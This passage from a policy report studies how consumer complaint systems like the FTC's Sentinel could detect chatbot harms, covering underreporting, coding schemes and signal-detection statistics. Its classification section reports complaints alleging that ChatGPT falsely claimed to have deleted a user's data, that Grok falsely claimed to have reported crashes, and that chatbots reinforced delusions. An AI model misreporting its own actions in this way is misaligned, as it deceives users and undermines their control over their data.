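| All losses | $5.3 billion | | $10.1 billion | | $80.7 billion |

The FTC's own high figure is $81.5 billion, and the small difference arises because the published inputs are rounded. The files account for about 53 percent of the money in the low estimate and 6.5 percent in the high one.

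The two estimates differ only in the row for the largest losses. The low estimate assumes that everyone who lost $10,000 or more reported it, which is hard to believe of a crime that leaves people too embarrassed to tell their families. The high estimate assumes that someone who lost $500,000 was no more likely to report it than someone who lost $1,500, which is also doubtful because Raval found that reporting rose with the size of the loss.

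Nobody has measured how often people report very large losses. None of Raval's nine cases had an average loss of $10,000 or more, yet losses above $100,000 made up 70 percent of the dollars that older adults reported losing in 2025, according to *Elder fraud losses hit $3B as investment scams surge 42%, FTC says* (Almazora, 2026). Only 6,769 reports described losses that large, and they averaged roughly $310,000. The national estimate therefore depends mostly on how many other people had similar losses and did not report them. The FTC concedes that underreporting, "particularly when losses are high, is not well understood".

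The Consumer Federation of America's *Americans Lost an Estimated $148 Billion to Online Scams & Crimes* (2026) estimates that online scams and crimes cost people of all ages over seven times what was reported to the FBI, which implies that at most 14 percent of the money was reported. Fortune mentions estimates of more than $500 billion a year, against $15.9 billion in reported losses, or about 3 percent. These figures cover different crimes and rest on different assumptions, so their overlap with the FTC's range only slightly supports it.

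### A rough estimate for chatbots

In October 2025 OpenAI estimated that about 0.07 percent of the people who used ChatGPT in a given week showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, and about 0.15 percent showed indicators of suicidal planning or self-harm. With roughly 800 million weekly users, that is 560,000 and 1.2 million people respectively, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT safeguards for mental health conversations*. The groups overlap, so the combined number is between 1.2 million and 1.76 million.

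At most about 20 of the released FTC complaints allege this kind of harm. That count includes the 13 entries in the FedScoop file about manipulation, secret experiments or psychological harm, and up to six of the complaints Gizmodo printed. Some of the 13 concern other companies. A strict count would include only the three complaints from spring 2025 in which ChatGPT allegedly reinforced a user's false beliefs.

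Dividing 20 by 1.2 million would not give a reporting propensity, because users can show signs of a crisis without ChatGPT having caused it or made it worse. People had psychotic episodes and planned suicide long before chatbots existed, and many now mention this to a chatbot because they already talk to it about the rest of their lives. The conversation may have helped some of these users.

The estimate needs four more assumptions, none of which has good data behind it:

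- **The share who live in the United States.** Nearly all complaints to the FTC come from there, though a few came from abroad. The table uses 10 to 25 percent.
- **How many people show signs over a year.** If the same people appear every week, the yearly number equals the weekly one. If a typical person shows signs for about five weeks, it is ten times larger.
- **The share whom the chatbot harmed.** The table uses anything from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10. This is the most important assumption and the least certain.
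- **The accuracy of OpenAI's detection.** The table takes the figures at face value, though errors could be large. A method that wrongly flagged 1 user in 2,000 would produce 400,000 false cases a week, most of the 560,000 in the psychosis and mania group.

| | Fewest people harmed | Middle | Most people harmed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users showing signs in a week | 1.2 million | 1.5 million | 1.76 million |
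| Share in the United States | 10% | 15% | 25% |
| Yearly number as a multiple of weekly | 1 | 3 | 10 |
| Share harmed by the chatbot | 0.1% | 1% | 10% |
| People harmed in a year | 120 | 6,750 | 440,000 |
| Complaints to the FTC | 20 | 10 | 3 |
| Reporting propensity | 17% | 0.15% | 0.0007% |

The result ranges from about one harmed person in six to one in 150,000. The middle column only illustrates the calculation and is no better supported by evidence than the others.

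The dates don't quite match either, because most of the complaints predate OpenAI's figures. ChatGPT had about 700 million weekly users when Gizmodo published its set. OpenAI had also just updated its default model, and *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) reports a 65 to 80 percent reduction in responses that fell short of the company's standards. Users may therefore have been at greater risk when most of the complaints were written than in the month the figures cover. The released files may also be incomplete, which would make the true number of complaints higher.

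If people reported harm from chatbots as often as they report mass-market fraud, 20 complaints would mean about 420 people harmed. In the middle column, about 675,000 Americans show signs of a crisis during the year, so ChatGPT would have harmed about 1 in 1,600 of them. If it harmed a larger share, people must report this harm less often than fraud. That seems likely, because the harm is hard to recognize and few people would think of telling the FTC.

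OpenAI could narrow the range considerably by having clinicians read a random sample of the flagged conversations, with suitable privacy protections, and judge how often the chatbot had encouraged a delusion or a plan for suicide. This would replace the weakest assumption in the table with a measurement, though it would not prove what happened to the users afterward.

### When missing reports matter

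A low propensity to report does little damage if it stays constant, because reports still rise and fall with harm as long as there are enough of them to outweigh chance. Analysts can also compare two products if users are equally likely to report harm from either and the exposure to each is known.

A regulator can also learn that a problem exists even when each person harmed is unlikely to report it. Suppose a failure harms 100 people, each of whom independently has a 6 percent chance of reporting it. The chance that nobody reports it is 0.94 to the 100th power, or about 0.2 percent. If each person's chance of reporting is instead 0.15 percent, the middle chatbot figure, the chance that nobody reports it is 86 percent. For a 95 percent chance of at least one report, about 50 people would have to be harmed at the 6 percent rate, and about 2,000 at the 0.15 percent rate. A single report is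 rarely enough to start an investigation, so the number harmed before one starts would usually be higher.

The bigger danger is that victims in some places are more likely to report than victims in others. Suppose a scam cheats 100 people in each of two towns, and 6 percent of victims report it in the first town but 2 percent in the second. The repository will contain six complaints from the first town and two from the second, and an investigator might reasonably conclude that the scam is three times as common in the first. More data won't correct this, because with 10,000 victims in each town the ratio would still be three to one, and it would look more convincing.

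Severity can make a failure more or less likely to be reported. Raval's results suggest that large frauds are overrepresented in Sentinel relative to small ones, which helps in finding the worst cases. With chatbots, the most serious harms could instead be underrepresented. A user annoyed by a billing error can complain, but if a user dies by suicide, a complaint depends on a relative finding the conversation. A set of mostly minor complaints is therefore poor evidence that serious harm is rare.

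Changes in the number of reports over time are the hardest to explain. Between 1998 and 2005, reports to the FDA of serious drug reactions rose 2.6-fold and reports of fatal ones rose 2.7-fold. Lexchin notes that serious reports grew four times faster than outpatient prescriptions, so greater use can't explain most of the rise. More dangerous drugs or a greater willingness to report could, and publicity can change that willingness within days.

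The FTC's estimates have the same weakness. The FTC applies fixed reporting rates from past cases to each year's reported losses, so if victims became more willing to report, its estimate of unreported losses would rise even though fewer losses went unreported.

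## How reports are classified and what the categories miss

A report that reaches a regulator can still go unread if it has the wrong event code. The code may understate how badly someone was hurt or attribute the problem to the wrong part of the product, and sometimes the agency's list has no suitable category.

### What a code does

Deaths are the only category in which the FDA routinely reviews every report, according to Lalani and colleagues (2021) in *Reporting of Death in US Food and Drug Administration Medical Device Adverse Event Reports*. A report in any other category may not be reviewed.

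The FTC's *Privacy Impact Assessment Sentinel Network Services (SNS)* (2025) describes Sentinel as a database in which more than 2,600 law enforcement users run their own searches by company, phone number, location or type of scam. They can also set alerts for reports that match their search. An investigator who relies on an alert for one category won't be notified of a similar complaint filed under another.

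Who chooses the codes also varies. Some consumers answer questions online, while others phone and a customer service representative fills in the form. Outside organizations upload complaints in bulk, sometimes with categories they devised for another purpose. In the FedScoop file, a complaint about Anthropic that came from the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau has the heading "Transaction was not authorized". That heading suits a billing dispute, but a form about payments has no obvious place for a complaint about what a chatbot said.

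### Deaths filed as something else

Each MAUDE report has an outcome label of death, injury, malfunction or other. According to *Device-related patient outcomes for coronary stents*, "death" applies when the device may have caused or contributed to a death, or when the clinical cause of death is unknown.

Lalani and colleagues tested how often reporters do. Their software searched narratives from the end of 1991 to April 2020 for terms that suggested a death, such as "patient expired". It selected 290,141 reports, of which 151,145 already had the death label. The researchers then read a random sample of 1,000 from the remaining 138,996 and found that 23 percent described a patient's death. Applied to the whole group, that share gives roughly 31,552 deaths under other labels. The proportion of all deaths that were filed elsewhere is then:

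31,552 ÷ (151,145 + 31,552) = 17 percent

MedTech Dive reported that 23 percent of the reports selected by the software had the wrong label, but the researchers drew that sample only from reports without the death label. AHRQ's *Reporting of death in US Food and Drug Administration medical device adverse event reports*, a summary by a US government health research agency, gives the 17 percent figure, which is the better measure of how many deaths a search by label would miss.

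Both percentages only approximate an error rate. They may count some correctly classified reports as errors, because the rules don't require the death label when the reporter had good reason to think the death was unrelated to the device. They may also miss some misclassified deaths, because the software could find only deaths described in terms it searched for. The calculation also treats every existing death label as correct, although one of the two death labels on AI device reports was for a death that the caller later said was unrelated.

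Even so, tens of thousands of reports that mentioned a death were not filed under the one category the FDA always reads. ICIJ's *Medical device-related deaths being 'miscategorized' in key US database, study finds* notes that the result appears to support the organization's earlier investigation of medical implants, which found the same kind of misfiling.

Sentinel's categories describe a type of product, business or scam, but not severity. A report that a chatbot told someone to stop taking prescribed medication could therefore end up in the same category as a complaint about a missing cancel button.

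### Problems and causes

The cause code on a report is often a guess, because someone has to choose it before anyone has investigated. For this reason, reports about the GM ignition switch ended up under several different parts of the car.

The FDA's device codes partly avoid this by separating the problem from its explanation. They follow a shared vocabulary from the International Medical Device Regulators Forum, a group of national regulators. Annex A covers what someone observed going wrong with the device. Its broad groups include "Output Problem" and "Computer Software Problem", and each contains narrower terms, such as an incorrect or imprecise reading. It also has codes for insufficient information and for cases where no suitable term exists. Other annexes cover what the manufacturer's investigation found and concluded.

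Report categories work well for a broken part but are less useful for an AI device, because "incorrect reading" could describe an error by the model, a blurred image or an expired test strip. Researchers who wanted to know how many AI device reports involved the algorithm had to read the narratives.

### Where would Sentinel put a chatbot?

The FTC's latest posted list of Sentinel categories, from October 2024, has 98 entries, including separate ones for funeral services, eye care and prepaid phone cards, but none for AI or chatbots.

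A complaint about a model's conduct could fall under several categories. "Computer Equipment & Software" covers the quality of software programs, but "Phone Devices, Accessories & Services" includes apps. "Privacy & Data Security" would suit a complaint about stored conversations, and "Website Content" is for material that no other category fits better. The Utah mother's complaint about her son fits none of these well and would probably end up in "Other Misc."

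The FedScoop file doesn't show the category of each complaint, but many entries end with tags. The tag "Tech Platform Misconduct" appears on a complaint about Grok's antisemitic posts, a dispute over an annual Claude subscription and a complaint about an Instagram marketing service. Only one of the two identically worded complaints about the Grok character Ani has this tag, so someone searching by it would miss the other. The file doesn't explain who or what assigned the tags, so the mismatch doesn't prove careless coding.

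Searching by company name avoids some of these problems but still depends on spelling. The same file contains "Antrophics" for Anthropic and "Chat got" for ChatGPT. The two Ani complaints spell "AI" with a lowercase L instead of a capital I, a difference that readers would hardly notice but that would keep a search for "AI" from matching.

#### The cost of adding a category

The FTC could add a chatbot category, but frequent category changes make it harder to compare years. For example, the FTC's *Consumer Sentinel Product Code Descriptions* (2019) listed smartwatches under "Connected Consumer Devices: General". The FTC's *Consumer Sentinel Network Subcategory Definitions* (2021) had a category for "Connected Non-Wearable Devices", which by its name excluded them. By October 2024, the FTC grouped smartwatches with phones and put other connected devices with home appliances. Anyone counting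 smartwatch complaints over those years would have to track them across categories.

A long list of categories makes it harder to choose the right code. The FTC told Sentinel members in spring 2025 that keeping the categories "concise and current" helps them understand the data. When a new kind of product appears, adding a category keeps the list current but makes it longer.

The FBI's internet crime center avoided this problem in its 2025 report by keeping its crime categories and tracking AI as a separate descriptor, according to PPC Land. A fake investment scheme can therefore count as both investment fraud and AI-related. KTVU's *FBI report adds AI-enabled scams for the first time* (2026) reports 22,364 AI-related complaints and $893 million in losses. The center receives nearly 3,000 complaints a day, so these make up about 2 percent of its total. However, the descriptor mostly captures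 people using AI to cheat other people, and a victim who never realized that a voice was cloned may not mention AI. A similar tag in Sentinel would need to separate misuse of AI from failures in a model's behavior.

### Categories designed for AI incidents

Researchers have built several classification systems specifically for AI. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) divides them by whether they classify the harm or its cause.

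The AI Harm Framework from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University separates tangible harm, which requires observable injury, loss or damage, from intangible harm. It also distinguishes harm that has happened from harm that might happen. The domain taxonomy of the MIT AI Risk Repository sorts cases by subject, such as misinformation or privacy and security, into seven domains and 24 subdomains.

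MIT's causal taxonomy classifies problems by whether a person or an AI caused them, whether they were intentional, and whether they came before or after deployment. A more technical system, Goals, Methods, and Failures (GMF), records what the AI was for, what technology it used, and what went wrong inside it. Coders mark each GMF label as "known" or "potential" so they can record a suspicion without presenting it as a finding.

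The AI Incident Database, a public collection of cases drawn largely from news coverage, hosts all of these classification systems but has not applied any of them to every case. Its founder assumed that reasonable people could classify the same incident differently. Sidhu and colleagues consider such differences less serious than disagreement over what counts as an incident, because a database can use several classifications at once, while legal duties depend on definitions.

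Unlike a complaint repository, the database groups reports of the same event into one incident. An analysis of its records found 3,805 reports on 815 incidents, or about 4.7 each. Sidhu and colleagues list as an open question whether a recurring failure should count as one incident or many. A chatbot that makes the same false promise to thousands of users could therefore count as one incident or as thousands.

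### One complaint under six schemes

A complaint in the FedScoop file shows how much these choices matter. The user had cleared ChatGPT's memory, and the settings page confirmed that nothing was saved, but ChatGPT still brought up personal details in a conversation. When the user asked it to delete their name, ChatGPT said it had done so and showed an updated memory, but later recalled both the name and the user's school. When the user asked why, it attributed this to "system context" or a "temporary cache" and told them not to worry.

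The complaint contains at least two problems. ChatGPT apparently still had access to personal details that the user believed were gone, and it told the user that it had deleted something when it had not, or not completely. Its explanation may have been a third problem, since chatbots can make up technical reasons. One possible cause is that ChatGPT can draw on past conversations as well as its list of saved memories, so a fact deleted from the list may still be available from a past conversation.

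The codes below are plausible choices under each scheme, and another coder might choose differently. The device codes would not normally apply to a chatbot, but they show how a medical regulator would describe the event.

| Scheme | Likely code | What the code leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Sentinel | Privacy & Data Security | The false statement about deletion |
| Device problem codes (Annex A) | Output Problem or Computer Software Problem | That the output was about the chatbot's own actions |
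| CSET harm framework | Intangible harm | What the chatbot did |
| GMF | Conversation; language model; a "potential" technical failure | The effect on the user |
| MIT causal taxonomy | AI, unintentional, after deployment | Nearly everything specific to the case |
| MIT domain taxonomy | Privacy and security, or misinformation | Whichever problem the coder did not choose |

The Sentinel code is correct, since its definition includes the storage and disposal of consumer data. But it would put the complaint among reports of data breaches and unwanted data sharing, where an investigator looking for chatbots that make false claims would have no reason to search.

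MIT's causal code is accurate too, but most complaints about a chatbot's conduct would get the same code. The label "unintentional" is debatable, because the user calls the behavior deceptive and the complaint contains no evidence of anyone's intent.

Using several schemes together would capture more of what happened. A coder could record an intangible harm, a privacy problem, misinformation and a possible technical failure. But no label would cover the most useful fact, that the chatbot claimed to have done something it had not done.

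Other complaints in the same file describe similar behavior. One user says ChatGPT claimed it couldn't remember an account recovery code, then displayed the full code in a new conversation. Another says DeepSeek's chatbot promised that it kept no logs, although the company's privacy policy said it collected chat history. Both complaints could reasonably go under privacy. But the complaint that Grok falsely claimed to have reported 16 crashes would probably go under software, and the one about ChatGPT giving a man fake job offers might go under "Job Scams & Employment Agencies". All four are about a chatbot making false claims about its own actions or abilities, but someone would probably have to read the narratives to connect them.

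### Software as a coder

No agency could reread millions of narratives by hand for every new category, so software would have to do most of the rereading. Researchers have used software on device reports for years. *Adverse Events in Robotic Surgery* describes a tool that searched more than 2.9 million MAUDE records from 2000 to 2013 for reports involving surgical robots. The tool then extracted from the narratives the type of malfunction, the patient's complications and what the surgical team did to recover.

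The search for misfiled deaths by Lalani and colleagues shows both the value and the limits of looking for particular words. It narrowed a huge database to about 139,000 reports that might contain such a death, but more than three quarters of them did not, so a reader would have to check about four reports to find each death.

Newer methods compare meaning instead of matching words. In *Automating AI Failure Tracking*, Russo, Orlando and colleagues (2025) tested software that links a new report to the right case in the AI Incident Database. The software turns each text into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, then ranks existing incidents by their similarity to the report. On 475 test reports, models that work this way ranked incidents more accurately than traditional word matching. Using full descriptions as well as titles improved the ranking measures by 15 to 25 percentage points,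 but the length of the description made little difference.

This supports keeping narratives, because a title, like a category label, contains little information. But the task was easier than coding complaints in two ways. Several news articles about one event usually share names, places and dates, whereas two users describing the same chatbot failure may have only the failure in common. The software also ranks only incidents already in the database, so it has no correct match for a new kind of failure, which is the kind early warning depends on detecting.

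A 2025 paper on classifying consumer complaints, by Ning Sun, Ričardas Zitikis and others, still described nuance and context as a challenge for machines. Current language models read much better than the small models in these tests, and a misspelled company name should rarely confuse them. Legal language could be a more persistent source of error. The complaint about fake job offers uses the headings "Document Forgery Phase" and "Sustained Deception", and a careless human or machine coder could mistake it for a report about a criminal recruiter.

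#### How to tell whether the coding is good

Classification software can have a seemingly good accuracy rate even when it is useless. In the FedScoop file, at most 42 of the 182 readable entries mainly allege a behavioral failure. Software that never applied that label would still classify at least 140 entries correctly, or about 77 percent.

Researchers often use a measure called Cohen's kappa to correct for this:

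kappa = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) ÷ (1 − agreement expected by chance)

If a person and a model each mark 23 percent of the entries as behavioral failures, they would agree on about 65 percent of entries by chance (0.23² + 0.77²). If they actually agree on 90 percent, kappa is about 0.72, where 1 is perfect agreement. The software that never finds a failure has a kappa of 0. Two people should also classify the same entries independently, because a model can't be expected to agree with human coders more than the coders agree with each other.

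Even highly accurate classification software would produce mostly false flags if an agency ran it on every report. If 1,000 of the 3 million fraud reports from 2025 described a chatbot's misconduct, software that caught 95 percent of them and wrongly flagged 1 percent of the rest would flag 950 real cases and about 30,000 false ones. Only 3 percent of its flags would be correct. On the 182 FedScoop entries, which already concern four named AI companies, the same software would flag about 40 real cases and one or two false ones. Narrowing the search by company first therefore makes the flags much more reliable, provided that the search allows for misspellings.

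The FTC may already use software to assign some codes. The complaint about the deleted name ends with the tag "#BREPredictedPSC", and one about Grok inventing information ends with "#MLPredictedPSC". "PSC" probably stands for "Product Service Code", since a federal data catalog lists Sentinel's categories as *Product Service Codes for the Consumer Sentinel Network*, and "ML" usually stands for machine learning. The FTC says in its AI policy that it does not use custom AI models, so any prediction may come from a commercial product or from an organization that forwards complaints. The file doesn't include the predicted codes, so outsiders can't check them.

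### Free text or fixed fields?

Free text can capture a failure that nobody foresaw. The Saturn driver's narrative, which mentioned knees and keys, was useful even though the report was given two wrong codes, and analysts can apply a new category to old narratives. Fixed fields produce quick, comparable counts and allow a report to be routed as soon as it arrives. They also cost less to process, and a menu may be easier than a blank box for someone who has little time or limited English.

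Fixed fields work worst when they ask people to interpret what happened. Car owners often named the wrong component, and a chatbot user is even less likely to know whether a false answer came from the model, a memory feature or a search tool. Fields that ask for facts work better, but people leave those blank too, as with age in fraud reports.

Neither agency staff nor better software can recover a fact that someone left out of a free-text complaint. Few people complaining about a chatbot think to mention which version they used or whether its memory was on, and the company may have changed both by the time anyone asks. A form should have fields for facts that would be hard to reconstruct later and let people describe what the chatbot did in their own words. Agency staff or software could then assign several codes to one report and revise them as more information comes in.

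Complaints can be recoded only while their narratives exist. Under the FTC's five-year limit, the Utah mother's complaint becomes eligible for deletion in March 2030. If the FTC created a chatbot category after that, the category's count could omit her complaint.

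## Telling a real signal from noise

Twelve complaints that a chatbot gave dangerous medical advice could mean that the chatbot is dangerous, that it is popular, or that a television program asked viewers to complain. Statistical methods can show whether twelve is more than chance would produce, but explaining an excess takes other evidence. Drug regulators have used these methods for many years, so most of what researchers know about how accurate the methods are comes from reports of drug side effects.

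### Comparing a product with its rivals

Disproportionality analysis tests whether a problem makes up a larger share of one product's reports than of other products' reports. It doesn't require data on how much each product is used, so it suits databases that contain only reports.

The calculation starts from a two-by-two table. The numbers here are invented, for a repository with 10,000 complaints about chatbots:

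| | Dangerous medical advice | All other problems | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot A | a = 12 | b = 488 | 500 |
| All other chatbots | c = 76 | d = 9,424 | 9,500 |

The proportional reporting ratio (PRR) divides the problem's share of Chatbot A's complaints by its share of everyone else's:

PRR = [a ÷ (a + b)] ÷ [c ÷ (c + d)] = 2.4% ÷ 0.8% = 3.0

The reporting odds ratio (ROR) uses odds instead of shares:

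ROR = (a ÷ b) ÷ (c ÷ d) = 3.05

The PRR and ROR are close here because the problem is rare. If it made up 40 percent of A's complaints and 20 percent of the others', the PRR would be 2 and the ROR about 2.7. The choice between them is partly national habit. British regulators use the PRR and a Dutch drug safety foundation uses the ROR, according to *Privacy preserving data anonymization of spontaneous ADE reporting system dataset*.

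A ratio above 1 could still be luck, so analysts also set thresholds. A typical set appears in *Signal mining of botulinum toxin type A adverse events*. It requires at least three reports, plus one of two further results. Either the PRR is at least 2 with a chi-square of at least 4, or the lower end of the ROR's 95 percent confidence interval is above 1. Chi-square measures how far the four counts are from what they would be if product and problem were unrelated, and chance alone produces a value of 4 or more slightly less than 5 percent of the time. The confidence interval comes from:

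ln(ROR) ± 1.96 × √(1/a + 1/b + 1/c + 1/d)

Chatbot A passes easily, with a chi-square of about 14 and an interval from 1.6 to 5.6.

These cutoffs are conventions, and some researchers choose stricter ones. *Real-world pharmacovigilance of drug-related bone metabolism disorders* sets the PRR cutoff at 3 and reserves its "high-confidence" label for pairs that pass four measures. The European Medicines Agency's *GVP Module IX Addendum I* recommends objective criteria for choosing which pairs to investigate. Without them, an analyst who looks through 1,000 unrelated product-problem pairs could find up to about 20 that look suspicious by chance, and then pick whichever fits a theory.

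### Why analysts shrink small counts

Suppose a new product, Chatbot B, has only 20 complaints, and one of them is about dangerous medical advice. Its PRR is about 5.7, nearly twice Chatbot A's, because of a single report. The three-report minimum would reject this signal, but a fixed minimum also dismisses two reports entirely while treating three as sufficient.

Shrinkage handles this more gradually. The analyst works out how many reports the product would have if it were average, then adds a half to both the observed and the expected count. The formula in *A systemic pharmacovigilance assessment of ophthalmic atropine* is:

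expected = (product's reports × reports of the problem) ÷ all reports

shrunk ratio = (observed + 0.5) ÷ (expected + 0.5)

| | Observed | Expected | Plain ratio | Shrunk ratio | Lower bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot A | 12 | 4.4 | 2.7 | 2.6 | 1.3 |
| Chatbot B | 1 | 0.18 | 5.7 | 2.2 | 0.2 |

The added halves barely affect A's ratio but cut B's by more than half. This amounts to assuming that a product is average until enough reports suggest otherwise. The lower bound separates the two even more clearly, since only A's is above 1. Published studies usually give the base-2 logarithm of the shrunk ratio, called the information component, and look for a lower bound above 0, which is the same test.

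Shrinkage reduces false alarms but can delay true ones. Two detailed, credible accounts of a chatbot encouraging suicide would fall below every threshold here, but a sensible regulator would still investigate them.

### How the comparison can mislead

A disproportionality measure depends on everything else people complain about. Suppose Chatbot A's owner raises its price and 1,000 customers object to their bills. A's 12 medical complaints are now 0.8 percent of its 1,500 complaints, the same share as its rivals have. The PRR falls to 1 and the signal disappears, although the medical advice is as dangerous as before. Leaving billing complaints out of the table would fix this, if someone had coded them correctly.

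A large number of complaints about one product can also hide a problem with another. If one chatbot draws a huge number of complaints about medical advice, the background share of such complaints rises and every other chatbot looks better by comparison. This masking is especially likely in databases dominated by one or a few products. In one set of AI device reports described earlier, most came from a single mammography system, so comparing any other device with the rest would mostly mean comparing it with that system.

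People who use a product may also differ from other people before they start using it. *Exploring the complexities of disproportionality analysis in pharmacovigilance* (Hammad, Naylor and colleagues, 2025) describes two false alarms about drugs. Early analyses found too many reports of ALS, a fatal nerve disease, among people taking statins for cholesterol, but later studies found no increased risk. Other analyses linked a group of diabetes drugs, the SGLT2 inhibitors, to kidney injury. That signal disappeared when researchers used a more suitable comparison group, and some later studies suggested that the drugs may even protect the kidneys. All the paper's authors work for the drug company Takeda, which has an interest in stressing false alarms, but regulators or independent researchers can check both examples.

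The same thing could easily happen with chatbots. A companion app that attracts lonely or depressed users would probably get more complaints about self-harm than a coding assistant, even if it handled those conversations better. Comparing it with other companion apps would be fairer.

Published analyses often omit details that readers need to judge such choices. Hammad and colleagues cite a review of 100 analyses, in which 78 percent lacked clear definitions of the cases, the reactions or the comparators, and 32 percent did not state a threshold. *Pharmacoepidemiology in chronic diseases* recommends checking a result by repeating the analysis on another country's reports. A pattern that appears in both countries is less likely to come from one country's reporting habits, although international publicity could still produce it in both.

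### How often do signals prove right?

The best evidence on timing comes from Alvarez, Hidalgo and colleagues (2010), in *Validation of statistical signal detection procedures in eudravigilance post-authorization data*. For 191 medicines sold in Europe, they listed the side effects that regulators added to the product information between September 2003 and March 2007. They then ran a PRR screen on the reports from those years to see whether it would have flagged each side effect before regulators raised it.

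Of 405 medically important reactions, the screen flagged 217 (54 percent) before regulators did, by an average of 2.45 years. It flagged 79 later than regulators and missed 109. The average covers only the 217 reactions caught early, so it overstates the benefit for a typical reaction. The screen also produced 1,561 flags that staff would have had to assess, or 7.2 for each reaction caught early. Some of the other flags may have been for real reactions that regulators hadn't confirmed by 2007. Alvarez and colleagues concluded that screening should supplement other methods rather than replace them.

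Signals that have already passed a human review do much better. The FDA publishes a quarterly list of potential drug safety signals. Its *New Safety Information or Potential Signals of Serious Risks* describes these as risks under evaluation, with no conclusion yet about cause. *Characterization and corroboration of safety signals* (2022) followed the 603 signals the agency listed from 2008 to 2019. By the end of 2021, the FDA had resolved 413 of them, and 322 of those (78 percent) had led to regulatory action, nearly always a change to the drug's label.

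But regulatory action doesn't prove that a drug caused the harm. The researchers found relevant published studies for 57 resolved signals from 2014 and 2015, and the studies supported the FDA's action in only 17 cases. The FDA's separate drug monitoring program, the Sentinel Initiative (unrelated to the FTC's Consumer Sentinel), had published assessments of four of the signals, and none supported the agency's action. The FDA may have had unpublished evidence, or it may have acted on weak evidence because a label warning is easy to add.

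About two thirds of the FDA's major drug safety actions in 2009 relied on spontaneous reports, according to a review cited in *Drug safety assessment in clinical trials*.

Detecting failures is probably harder for chatbots than these results suggest. A drug's active ingredient stays the same for decades, so reports about it accumulate, and many come from doctors. A chatbot's maker can release a harmful update and withdraw it within weeks, as OpenAI did in April 2025. To find that kind of failure, an analyst has to compare current reports about the chatbot with those from its recent past.

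### Detecting a change over time

A Poisson test compares a count with the number that past experience would predict. It assumes that reports arrive independently of one another and at a steady average rate. If the expected number is λ, the chance of getting k or more is:

P(k or more) = 1 − e^(−λ) × [1 + λ + λ²/2! + … + λ^(k−1)/(k−1)!]

A small result means that the usual rate would rarely produce such a high count.

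#### An invented example

In this invented example, a chatbot has 100 million weekly users and harms 1 in 100,000 of them, or 1,000 people a week. One in 1,000 of those people complains to a regulator, so the regulator gets one complaint a week. An update then raises the rate of harm to 3 in 100,000, so the chatbot harms 3,000 people a week and the regulator gets three complaints.

If staff code every complaint correctly, the evidence builds quickly:

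| Weeks after the update | Complaints expected at the old rate | Complaints received | Chance of at least that many at the old rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 3 | 8% |
| 2 | 2 | 6 | 1.7% |
| 3 | 3 | 9 | 0.4% |
| 4 | 4 | 12 | 0.09% |

Three complaints in one week would be unremarkable, since the old rate would produce that many about one week in twelve. Twelve in four weeks is convincing evidence that the rate has risen, because the old rate would produce that many in only about one four-week period in 1,100. By then the update has harmed about 8,000 more people than the old version would have.

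Now suppose that staff file the same complaints in a broad category that receives 200 others a week. The weekly total rises from 201 to 203. A Poisson count typically varies by about its own square root, so the total over n weeks has a standard deviation of √(201n), while the update adds 2n complaints. The rise reaches three standard deviations, a common standard for ruling out chance, when:

2n = 3 × √(201n), which gives n = 9 × 201 ÷ 4 ≈ 450 weeks

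The rise in complaints would take almost nine years to stand out, and the update would cause about 900,000 additional harms in that time. Under the FTC's five-year limit, the earliest complaints could be gone long before then. In practice, the rise might never stand out, because a 1 percent drift in the other 200 complaints would be as large as the signal.

Poor coding therefore delays detection far more than underreporting does. If only half as many harmed users complained, the regulator would need eight weeks instead of four to collect the same evidence. A narrower category also shortens the wait greatly, to about 47 weeks if it contains 20 other complaints a week instead of 200.

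#### What the four-week result takes for granted

The counts in the table are averages. In about 46 percent of cases, fewer than 12 complaints would arrive in the first four weeks, and the analyst would need to wait longer for equally strong evidence.

The test also treats the old rate as known. The comparison is much weaker if the only earlier record is four complaints in the four weeks before the update. If the rate had not changed, at least 12 of the 16 complaints would fall in the later period about 4 percent of the time. An agency needs a long, consistently coded history to make a stronger comparison. NHTSA's defects office lacked a reliable baseline of this kind when it ran statistical tests on manufacturers' counts.

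An agency that monitors many products will also see more coincidences. If it runs the test on 1,000 categories every four weeks, it should expect about one result this extreme each time even if nothing has changed. The agency can check such a result by reading the narratives, which takes only minutes for 12 complaints.

### Duplicates

Twelve complaints may come from only four people who each complained three times. The count would then pass the Poisson test even though the number of people complaining had not changed.

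To remove duplicates, drug researchers keep only the last report the FDA received under each case number, as in *A Comprehensive Disproportionality Analysis of Drug‐Related Head Injury Reports*. This removes earlier versions of a report, but it can miss duplicates when, for example, a patient and a hospital report the same event separately, because their reports may have different case numbers.

News-based databases can have even more duplication. Mengesha and colleagues searched the OECD's AI incident monitor, which collects news stories automatically, for US cases of chatbots encouraging or failing to discourage self-harm. They found 8 matches for 2024 and 77 for 2025. Removing duplicates and general articles about the problem left one individual case for 2024 and three for 2025. The monitor groups stories within a four-day window, so news of a lawsuit or a long feature published weeks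 later can count as a new event.

The best way to handle duplicate reports of the same incident is to group reports that share a date, place, product and distinctive details, then count the groups. Deleting the duplicates would be a mistake because each may add different information. A hospital may know the software version, for example, while the patient may know what the screen displayed.

### Stimulated reporting

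Publicity can produce the same complaint counts as a harmful update. In the invented example, a news story that tripled the share of harmed users who complain would also raise complaints from one to three a week, and the Poisson test would give the same result. Hammad and colleagues list media coverage, lawsuits, regulatory action and patient support programs among the influences on drug reports. Complaints about Tesla's phantom braking also jumped after the Washington Post's article.

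The date of each event can help show whether publicity or a model update caused a rise in complaints. A news story can't cause harm that happened the month before, but it can persuade someone to report it. If publicity is responsible, many of the new reports will describe old events, whereas events caused by an update should cluster after its release. The analyst can also test only the reports that arrived before the story, or check whether complaints about rival chatbots rose at the same time.

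All of this requires both dates, and the FedScoop file lacks filing dates. Publicity makes complaint counts hard to interpret, but the reports it prompts can still be accurate, and one of them may be the first detailed account of a real failure.

### Campaigns, templates and machine-written complaints

An organized campaign violates the Poisson test's assumption that reports are independent, because one person's decision can produce thousands of reports. The five nearly identical letters about GPT-4o in the FedScoop file are a small example. The problem is far larger at the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), which takes complaints about lenders and credit bureaus.

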